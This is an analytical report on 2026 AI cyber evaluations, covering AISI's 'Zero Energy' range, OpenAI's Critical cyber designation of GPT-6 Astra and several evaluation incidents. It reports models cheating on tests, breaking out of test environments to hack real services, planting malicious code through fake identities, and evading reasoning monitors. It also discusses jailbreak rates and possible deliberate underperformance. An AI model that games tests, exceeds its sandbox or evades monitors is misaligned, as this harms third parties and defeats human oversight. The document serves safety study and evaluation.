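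Unlike an all-or-nothing test, "The Last Ones" measures partial progress. The institute counts how many of the 32 steps a model completes and plots the average against the number of tokens used, so improvement was visible before any model finished. Models were still making progress at the highest token limits tested, which went up to 100 million per attempt, 40 times the limit for the short tasks.

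Neither range was much like a well-defended network. AISI noted in July that they lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The institute had said in May that it was building harder ranges. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, AISI built a series of them after April in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on cyber defence.

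### "Zero Energy"

The hardest of these ranges, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. SpecterOps helped build it. It represents the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* lists protections including a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automatic security software on the machines. The institute told the model to obtain the hash, or scrambled form, of the password for the research section's main administrator account, and gave it no hints.

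AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) explains how this range differed from earlier ones. The designers of the earlier ranges planted a series of weaknesses, so there was always a route for a model to find. This range had no planted weaknesses, and the NCSC reviewed its security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the review found no complete route to the goal.

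This makes the test more realistic, but human experts had not shown that it could be solved, as they can for an ordinary task. If the institute had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, nobody could have known whether it failed because it was a weak attacker or because the network was secure. The range also had no fixed list of steps, which makes partial progress much harder to score than on "The Last Ones".

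Two later OpenAI models settled whether a route existed.

| Model | Released (2026) | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78% at the 95% confidence level, but the difference between 78% and 100% hardly matters for an attacker who can try again.

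The cost fell by about 60% between two models released less than three months apart. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times the short-task suite's limit of 2.5 million. At the same price per token, an attempt stopped at that limit would have cost about six dollars. The institute's horizons are therefore useful for comparing models, but they describe attackers who stop each attempt very early.

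Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It may be a new ability, but models also had less need for it in the earlier ranges, because those contained weaknesses that a model could simply find and use.

### How much the caveats matter

Several features of "Zero Energy" made it easier than a real attack. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't show what a customer could do with the public versions. Automatic security software was running, but no person or AI system watched for intruders or responded to them. The machines lacked security updates from September onwards. The institute also turned off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they worked poorly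 in the simulation. That may have helped a model whose task was to obtain a stored password.

The most serious flaw was a misconfigured router. The institute had meant the models to start outside the company's protected systems and break into its outward-facing machines first. The error let them reach internal servers directly, although they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute as saying that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise". The results therefore don't show whether the models could have made the first break-in.

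The institute's own review had missed the error, which is a reason to trust expert review less to ensure that a test measures what its designers intended. An accidental way in is especially suspect because, by July, the institute had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Still, real companies also misconfigure their routers, and the error can't explain everything. GPT-5.6 Sol probably faced the same faulty router and so had the same head start, but it failed every time.

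Other features made the test harder than many real attacks. The network was small and tidy, with no forgotten old systems and no employees to deceive. The models had no internet access and no human to guide them. The institute thinks a better scaffold or a larger budget could have improved the results, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as calling them "a floor, not a ceiling". They are a floor for what the models can do in a network like this one, but it is less clear that they are one for attacks on a company with a competent security team, which the test did not include.

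Irregular, which helped write some of the institute's short tasks, had tested GPT-6 Astra separately and reached a more cautious conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". "Hardened" has no agreed meaning, and Irregular's targets may have been better protected or its attempts shorter. OpenAI had by then placed both Astra models at the Critical level for cybersecurity in its own framework.

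On Irregular's network attack challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%, a much smaller gap than on "Zero Energy", which GPT-6 Astra solved every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. Irregular's test was nearly saturated, and small differences in reliability compound over a long attack. A model with a 94% chance of success at each of 50 independent steps would complete them all about 5% of the time. On evading detection, the one skill that "Zero Energy" didn't test, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

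Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. That seems fair, because many real networks are less well protected than the simulated one and many companies have nobody monitoring them at night. But Haigh said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

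### Five months of work, passed on first use

The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its "Zero Energy" range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November. If it had finished building the range shortly before then, a model that could solve it had already been on the market for two months.

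Part of the difficulty is that models keep improving while the evaluators build. Suppose a test takes G months to build and should stay unsolved for another M months. If horizons double every D months, then by the same arithmetic as for a safety buffer, its designers have to aim beyond the current frontier by a factor of

2^((G + M)/D).

For a test that takes five months to build and should last a year, the factor is about 4 if the doubling time is eight months, 12 if it is 4.7 months and 19 if it is four months. Designers who still relied on the 2025 estimate would have made the test far too easy.

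Every current model would fail a test 19 times beyond the frontier, and the evaluators would have to wait a year or more to learn whether it could be passed at all. A better approach is probably to build one network and vary its difficulty, for example by switching protections on one at a time or starting the model further inside. The institute plans something similar for the next version of "Zero Energy", which will isolate the parts of the network more strictly and have two starting positions, one outside and one inside. Comparing results from the two positions should show how much of the November result depended on the faulty router.

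The five months were still useful. The range revealed a difference between two models that looked similar on Irregular's network challenges, and it gave the NCSC a concrete result to show companies. But the institute did not get the period it had hoped for, in which models would fail the test and then gradually get closer to passing.

### What the series could have predicted

Scores in the institute's tests rose on every kind of task from 2023, so the direction of progress was predictable. By February 2026 the doubling time was short enough to suggest that models would complete the longest tasks within a couple of years. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reported the faster doubling rate alongside a government warning to companies in April, which brought the figures to people who could use them.

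The dates were much harder to predict. The February curve failed its next test, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 arrived. In May, after those results, the institute described its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law". CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian report on the December results, adds that the institute kept revising its forecasts upwards during 2026 and that progress still outran them. When forecasts keep missing in the same direction, the forecaster should shorten the next one without waiting for more evidence. Someone who did this in May would have been less surprised in November, though the rule doesn't predict a date either.

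Nobody could have used the curve to predict when a model would solve "Zero Energy", either. In May the institute had only two ranges and left both out of its horizon calculations, so it never measured the short tasks and the full attacks on the same scale. "Zero Energy" would have been particularly hard to place on such a scale, because there was no known route on which to time an expert. The best available evidence was that a model had completed a 20-hour attack on a weakly defended network in 6 of 10 attempts. This suggested that models would later succeed against harder networks, but not whether that would take six months or two years.

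The series may be more useful for predicting when other people will have the same ability. In July the institute found that the leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Haigh used a gap of four to six months to predict that open-weight models would probably match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. The institute was more cautious in July, warning that its finding didn't show whether open-weight models would reproduce the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It can help answer that question by running each new open-weight model on "Zero Energy" and seeing when one first completes it.

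## OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold: written in 2023, reached in 2026

OpenAI defined its Critical level for cybersecurity in December 2023, when models still failed most of the British institute's apprentice-level tasks. By the time the institute published its "Zero Energy" results, OpenAI had already placed GPT-6 Astra at that level. The case is a useful example of a company writing a threshold long before it needed one, then having to apply it to a real model.

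### What OpenAI wrote and what it promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated cyber risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. A model would be Critical if, with no human help, it could "develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels, across all software projects". (A zero-day exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about.) A model would also be Critical if it could invent and carry out a new kind of cyberattack on well-protected targets when told only the goal.

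OpenAI feared that a single person or group with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself. It called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

OpenAI promised to stop developing any model that reached Critical, or that it forecast would do so, until safeguards had brought the remaining risk down to High. It would release the model only if the remaining risk was Medium or lower. It also wanted dependable evidence that the model would not start a Critical-level task unless someone told it to. Independent auditors would check the evaluations.

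OpenAI illustrated this with a hypothetical case. Its staff discover a better prompting technique and calculate that a model still in training will reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity within six months. They stop work on the model, build the safeguards and have them audited before continuing.

In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced "all software projects" in the exploit condition with "many hardened real-world critical systems" and left the attack condition unchanged. A model that can break all software can also break many hardened systems, so the new exploit condition is easier to meet.

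OpenAI also stopped scoring the risk that remained after safeguards, because it now thought that rerunning capability tests on a model with safeguards was a poor way to judge them. Its leaders would instead decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and wrote that it would "halt further development" until it had. It replaced the promised audits with independent testing "when available and feasible".

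### Four weeks from suspicion to release

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating that summer. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, was Critical. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from test results a few days old.

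OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted weights. Monitors began checking Astra's written reasoning wherever it worked as an agent, including during training and testing.

OpenAI had also paused some training because its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks for certain frontier training. OpenAI held back its larger reinforcement learning runs (training that rewards a model for good results) for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

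On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model and, in the same post, judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, four weeks after the first suspicion. OpenAI restricted the use of Astra's cyber abilities far more than access to the model as a whole. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the company allowed defensive work such as secure code review but blocked exploit creation. Only a small group of testers could use the advanced cyber features, and vetted security teams were to get access later.

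### Turning the words into tests

The phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems" doesn't specify how many systems a model has to break or how well protected they should be. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that would suggest a model may have crossed the threshold. Experts can then investigate. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

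OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives reference scores for biology. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, the reference score is 31%, an estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile achieves, and Astra scored about 56%. The card gives none for the cyber tests, so outsiders can see that Astra did far better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not how much better a model had to be to count as Critical.

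OpenAI had retired its older cyber tests because models were scoring near the maximum. One replacement, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model earns credit for up to 16 steps towards taking control of the program, counted over five attempts. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one from 2024 and used that instead.

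OpenAI then collected 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. This is better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

The table below compares the two models on four other tests. OpenAI ran the upper two, and Irregular ran the lower two.

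| Test | What the model had to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code (best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software similar to that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and hardware with no planted flaws | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench | Carry out attacks with several stages | 27% | 59% |

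The evidence that most closely matched the wording of the exploit condition came from tests on two real products, a browser and the core of an operating system, which OpenAI did not name. Specialists gave Astra the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 subordinate agents. The specialists could stop Astra for safety and check its results, but could not offer it ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had an exploit that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines malicious web pages. The specialists then realised that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the public version, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

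These tests match some parts of the exploit condition better than others. The products were real and hardened, and Astra worked out the attacks without expert advice, although a person had to notice that it had beaten the wrong copy of the browser. Two products are not "many", so OpenAI presumably relied on the other tests to show breadth. Whether a browser is a "critical system" is also debatable. A browser flaw could expose banks and hospitals, but OpenAI reported no test on systems such as the computers that control a power grid.

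OpenAI did not specify which condition Astra had met. Its plain-language summary describes finding and exploiting flaws across many well-protected systems, which suggests that Astra met the exploit condition. OpenAI's list of in-house cyber tests does not include an attack on a whole network, so OpenAI had less evidence for the attack condition.

Both conditions also require the model to work alone, so a model that needed an occasional hint would not be Critical, even if a criminal group with one skilled member could supply the hint. OpenAI acknowledges that in most AI-assisted searches for flaws, a human researcher directs the model and steers it away from dead ends. Help Net Security notes that the British institute's December test did not measure this kind of help either. The High level covers some of these cases, so a model below Critical can still be dangerous.

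### What outsiders found

Irregular's finding that Astra's successes did not extend to fully hardened targets does not necessarily contradict the designation, because OpenAI's conditions refer to "hardened" targets, which is a lower bar. Irregular also concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but did not say whether the model had reached Critical.

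FrontierCyber sorts its challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 63% of the Easy ones, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the seven Elite ones. The predictions were not very good, since Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard (17%) than on Easy (14%). Failing all seven Elite challenges is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%. The Elite result is therefore weak evidence that the best-protected systems are beyond Astra's reach. But Astra also failed most of the Medium and Hard challenges, which would be surprising for a model that can break into almost anything.

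Some of the testers' apparent disagreement may come from the tools and access they gave Astra. In Irregular's browser example, Astra found a flaw in the JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. But Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which a real attacker would usually have needed another exploit to escape. Irregular also ran its tests without access to the public internet. In OpenAI's test, Astra had web access and dozens of agents, and it built the complete exploit chain.

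The British institute's "Zero Energy" test is more relevant to the attack condition, because the models had to devise their own route to a stated goal. CursDeGuvernare presented their behaviour as support for OpenAI's view that both Astra models had reached Critical, but did not make clear whether the institute itself had drawn that conclusion. The reading is reasonable, although the models did not carry out the attack from end to end because of the faulty router. The results also came out three months after OpenAI's decision, so they could support it only in retrospect.

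### Were the safeguards ready?

OpenAI planned for two dangers. A malicious user might direct Astra to attack something, or Astra might attack something nobody had told it to.

To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests and added separate programs that check conversations and block dangerous answers. In a test of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have about a 59% chance that at least one worked. The test covered only the model's own refusals, and an attacker would also have to get past the other safeguards.

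Four private companies tried to find jailbreaks that would get past all the layers of protection without making the model much worse at hacking, and none succeeded. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company then added protections against them. The search had access to Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal rules, which gave it an advantage over real attackers.

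To test whether Astra would attack without being told to, OpenAI gave it extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of runs, whereas Astra never did. As a second layer of protection, monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task, but they run alongside the task, so Astra may do harm before they stop it.

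OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed a worrying result on the day of release. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded internal monitors when testers told it to sabotage a task. Before the release, the British institute had found that Astra could control the content of its reasoning as instructed in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the second layer had therefore become less reliable in the model that most needed it, although monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better.

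Later in September, the institute found behaviour that the test with tempting targets had not predicted. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes a simulation in which Astra, with its cyber filters off, attacked targets outside its assignment. It wrote malicious code for another group's software, invented several people to vouch for the code, and tricked a reviewer into accepting it. The filters might have stopped this in the public version. But in 2023 OpenAI had wanted dependable evidence that a Critical model would not start such attacks by itself, and a clean result on one kind of test did not provide it.

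OpenAI did not release Astra until it was satisfied with the safeguards, but not all of them were ready when the model acquired the capability. On 7 August the model already existed, and some of the work on it still fell short of the security that OpenAI thought necessary. In the company's imaginary case, staff had six months' notice of a model that was still in training. With Astra, OpenAI had less than four weeks between suspecting that the model was Critical and designating it.

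It is also unclear whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. It stopped only the work that fell short of its new requirements. In its defence, it had not yet concluded in August that Astra was Critical, and it set the new requirements before restarting the large training run. But *Path to Astra* mostly states aims, such as safeguards that "robustly prevent" misuse. An outsider could not use these aims to check whether the next Critical model has enough protection.

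### What the early definition achieved

OpenAI says it published the framework so early to guide it in recognising progress in capability and planning its response. It adds that it had already used the framework this way in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High level in biology and it strengthened safeguards before they reached it.

By that standard, the early definition was useful. It established that a Critical model needs protection before release and also during development, which a company thinking mainly about customers can easily neglect. It also gave the staff who wanted to pause work on Astra a rule to cite. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have paused without that rule, especially so soon after the Hugging Face incident.

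In an early response, *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the 2023 version but thought it was vague and set its Critical thresholds too high. He also warned that it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit.

The Astra case mostly supports his view. Under the original exploit condition, OpenAI could have rated Astra High, because a model that failed 12 of the 22 Sandbox Bench challenges cannot exploit all software. The 2023 definition of High also mentioned developing valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, which fairly describes what Astra did to the browser. The attack condition might still have applied, but OpenAI had less evidence for it. The Critical designation therefore depended a good deal on the 2025 wording.

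OpenAI interpreted the vague terms cautiously in this case. A company under more commercial pressure could decide from the same evidence that two products are not "many" and keep its model at High, and it would be hard to prove that company wrong.

### Who should decide

Under both versions of the framework, OpenAI's leaders make the final decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group, but the board can overrule them. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company may consider feedback from the US government and the European Commission, among others, "where appropriate".

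There are good reasons for a developer to make the first judgement. It can test a model during training, before anyone else has access, and it can act overnight, as OpenAI did in August. Nor did OpenAI obviously play down Astra's abilities, since it used a more alarming label than Irregular's findings strictly required. (The label also advertises a powerful product, so this is not proof of disinterest.)

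The judgement that the safeguards are sufficient deserves more suspicion. OpenAI stood to gain from a quick release, and the public has seen only a summary of the internal report behind the decision. The British institute had limited time with the model before release and could not finish testing how well monitors would work while Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI can also relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would do this only if it judged that the overall risk would not meaningfully increase and that its safeguards would still be stronger than the competitor's.

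A developer should be free to declare its own model Critical, because a false alarm mostly hurts the developer. The case for requiring an independent body to agree is stronger when a developer declares its safeguards sufficient, because other people bear much of the harm if it is wrong.

Experience suggests that such a body would find flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American centre found two new ones in ChatGPT agent. The centre first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but it then combined them with a trick that hijacks the AI model itself, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. However, OpenAI takes part in this testing voluntarily. To approve releases without causing long delays, an independent body would need far more staff and money than the American centre has now.

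## When the tests mislead or cause harm: the summer of 2026

An independent body would have to rely on much the same tests as developers do. In the summer of 2026, some of these tests gave scores that nobody could interpret, and during others, models attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

Most of these methods had worked well enough on older models. Every test assumes that a model can't or won't do certain things, and a stronger model can make those assumptions false even when the tasks stay the same. Suppose evaluators ask a model to repair a program and use hidden checks on the same computer to decide whether the repair works. A weak model either repairs the program or fails, so its score measures skill at repairs. A stronger model might also find the hidden checks and satisfy them without fixing anything. The evaluators then can't tell what its score means unless they examine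 what it did.

Tests also stop being useful when models saturate them. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". Saturation is visible in the scores, but when a model has found a way around a test, its scores can still look plausible.

### Cheating in cyber tests

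In July Britain's AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of five OpenAI and Anthropic models in its capture-the-flag tests. The study counted a shortcut as cheating if it was outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Models may hack the target, since that is the task, but not the computer that runs the test. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat, and AISI doesn't claim that they intended to deceive anyone.

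The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tried to cheat, in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the other models had about as many runs as GPT-5.4, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably not due to chance, but the differences among the three OpenAI models could be. More capable models did not cheat more often. The institute thinks the details of a model's training matter more than its capability.

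These rates are lower bounds. The institute used another AI model to search the records for cheating, and when staff compared its verdicts with examples they had found by hand, they could not rule out that it missed some. If it caught 80% of the cheating, GPT-5.4's true rate would be about 18%. (This assumes few false alarms, which the institute had worked to reduce.)

The rates count attempts, including failed ones, so they don't show how much cheating raised the scores. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no model has obtained a published result by cheating. But reviewers can only remove the cheating they recognise, and checks that take less work are unreliable. When the institute asked the models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87%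 of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of a forbidden action in 40% of its cases.

Some scoring rules are especially vulnerable to cheating. Google DeepMind, for example, counts a cyber challenge as solved if the model succeeds once in 10 to 200 attempts. A model that tries to cheat in 10% of its attempts has a 65% chance of trying at least once in 10 attempts, and is practically certain to do so in 200. Anyone using this rule needs to read every successful attempt before counting it.

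### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of a result that stopped being robust. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR used more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon under three rules for scoring attempts that involved cheating.

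| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

Each rule involves a guess about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed, and counting it as success assumes it would have succeeded. Leaving the attempts out assumes the model cheats no more often on tasks it can't do than on tasks it can.

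The guess can change the estimated horizon fourfold. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks, with five honest successes, two honest failures and three attempts at cheating. Its success rate is 50% if the evaluators count the cheating as failure, 71% if they leave it out, and 80% if they count it as success. On the S-shaped curve that METR fits, with b = 0.7, those rates correspond to horizons of about 8, 20 and 32 hours.

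METR's real estimates differed much more, partly because its test suite has few long tasks. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative ones. Even the longest tasks take a person about a day, so any horizon far beyond that, such as the upper limit of 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work), is an extrapolation.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress if horizons double every four months. No ordinary safety buffer is large enough to cover that gap. In the earlier example, the developer acted when a model could do 8-hour tasks and expected danger at 32 hours. Depending on the estimate used, the same set of runs would put GPT-5.6 Sol either slightly above the 8-hour trigger or far above the 32-hour danger level.

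METR said none of its numbers was a robust measurement. It still judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR's conclusion is plausible, but its own test contributed little to it, so the outside check depended heavily on the developer's figures. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

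### When a model can recognise a test

Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that completing a task proves that a model has the ability. The cheating results show that this is true only if someone has checked how the model completed the task. Failure was always weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, and it is weaker still if the model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform.

Models often have plenty of clues that they are being tested. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment. Neither case shows that a model underperformed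 on purpose, but both suggest that evaluators shouldn't assume a model is unaware it is being tested.

Even a small chance of deliberate underperformance limits how reassuring a clean result can be. In the earlier example, a model had a 20% chance of being well past a threshold, and a clean result from sensitive tests cut that to about 0.5%. If there is a 10% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the tests and deliberately fail them, the same result leaves a 2.8% chance of danger. Perfectly sensitive tests would still leave 2.4%. Better tasks and bigger budgets can't remove the remaining risk, so evaluators need another kind of evidence, such as records of how the model behaves during ordinary work.

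METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If future models showed far fewer faults, METR could become more worried, since the models might have learned to hide them. The warning is sensible, but it puts developers in an awkward position, because both visible faults and their absence can count against a model. METR thinks the usual tests before release can't settle whether a model has few faults or is hiding them, and that outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

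### Tests that reached real people

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators usually switch off its safeguards and give it the tools an attacker would have. In July 2026 several organisations disclosed what this could lead to.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype broke into Hugging Face during a test for dangerous capabilities. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company had left out the filters it uses on its products because it wanted to measure maximum capability. The models were also less likely to refuse requests. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the models broke out of a controlled test environment and also hacked four other services, which OpenAI didn't name.

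Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and a fourth, from January, that the first search had missed. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the internet. Anthropic later widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents involved tests built by the same outside partner, Irregular. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures by several of its customers, starting with the one on 30 July, to a single faulty test scenario.

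The British institute's own incident began on 25 July, four days after it published its study of cheating. It had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff were comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models and 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

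The institute found that no real-world harm resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. By then the activity had been going on for up to three days, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs.

The incident also made the measurements less reliable. In some runs, faulty instructions led the model to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules, so a failure in those runs would be weak evidence of how skilled it was. (Mythos 5 also broke the rules in some runs with correct instructions.) One agent left accounts and other material online that later agents found and used, so the 122 runs were not independent trials. The result of 9 out of 43 therefore doesn't imply that Mythos 5 would have a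 21% rate elsewhere.

The institute said it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

### Did the model think it was all a simulation?

A model that attacks someone it believes to be fictional seems less alarming than one that knowingly attacks a real person. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulations to investigate what Mythos 5 believed about its targets. The model often reasoned that they were part of the test, but gave invalid reasons. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* adds that when the researchers repeatedly edited the model's background information to make clear that the target was a real person outside the test, the model attacked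 just as often.

The targets in these experiments were in fact simulated, so the model's conclusion was correct even if its reasons were bad. But Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people, which is harder to explain away. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other developers. They advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

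### The pause, and what changed

The institute suspended its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing at the end of September with help from the NCSC. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes. Staff have tightened controls on internet access and must now justify that access each time. They monitor runs live so that they can block a forbidden action before it does harm. They also design tests on the assumption that a model may go beyond its task, and run extra checks that it can solve the task in the intended way.

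Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that it restarted them with a program that detects attempts to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Some of its riskier training environments were still on hold at the start of September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic said its own systems would have immediately flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the British test. This may be true of its newer monitoring, but Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident in its own records.

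Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many of OpenAI's training and testing jobs had to wait for environments that met its stricter security requirements, and that safety research was among the first work to move to them.

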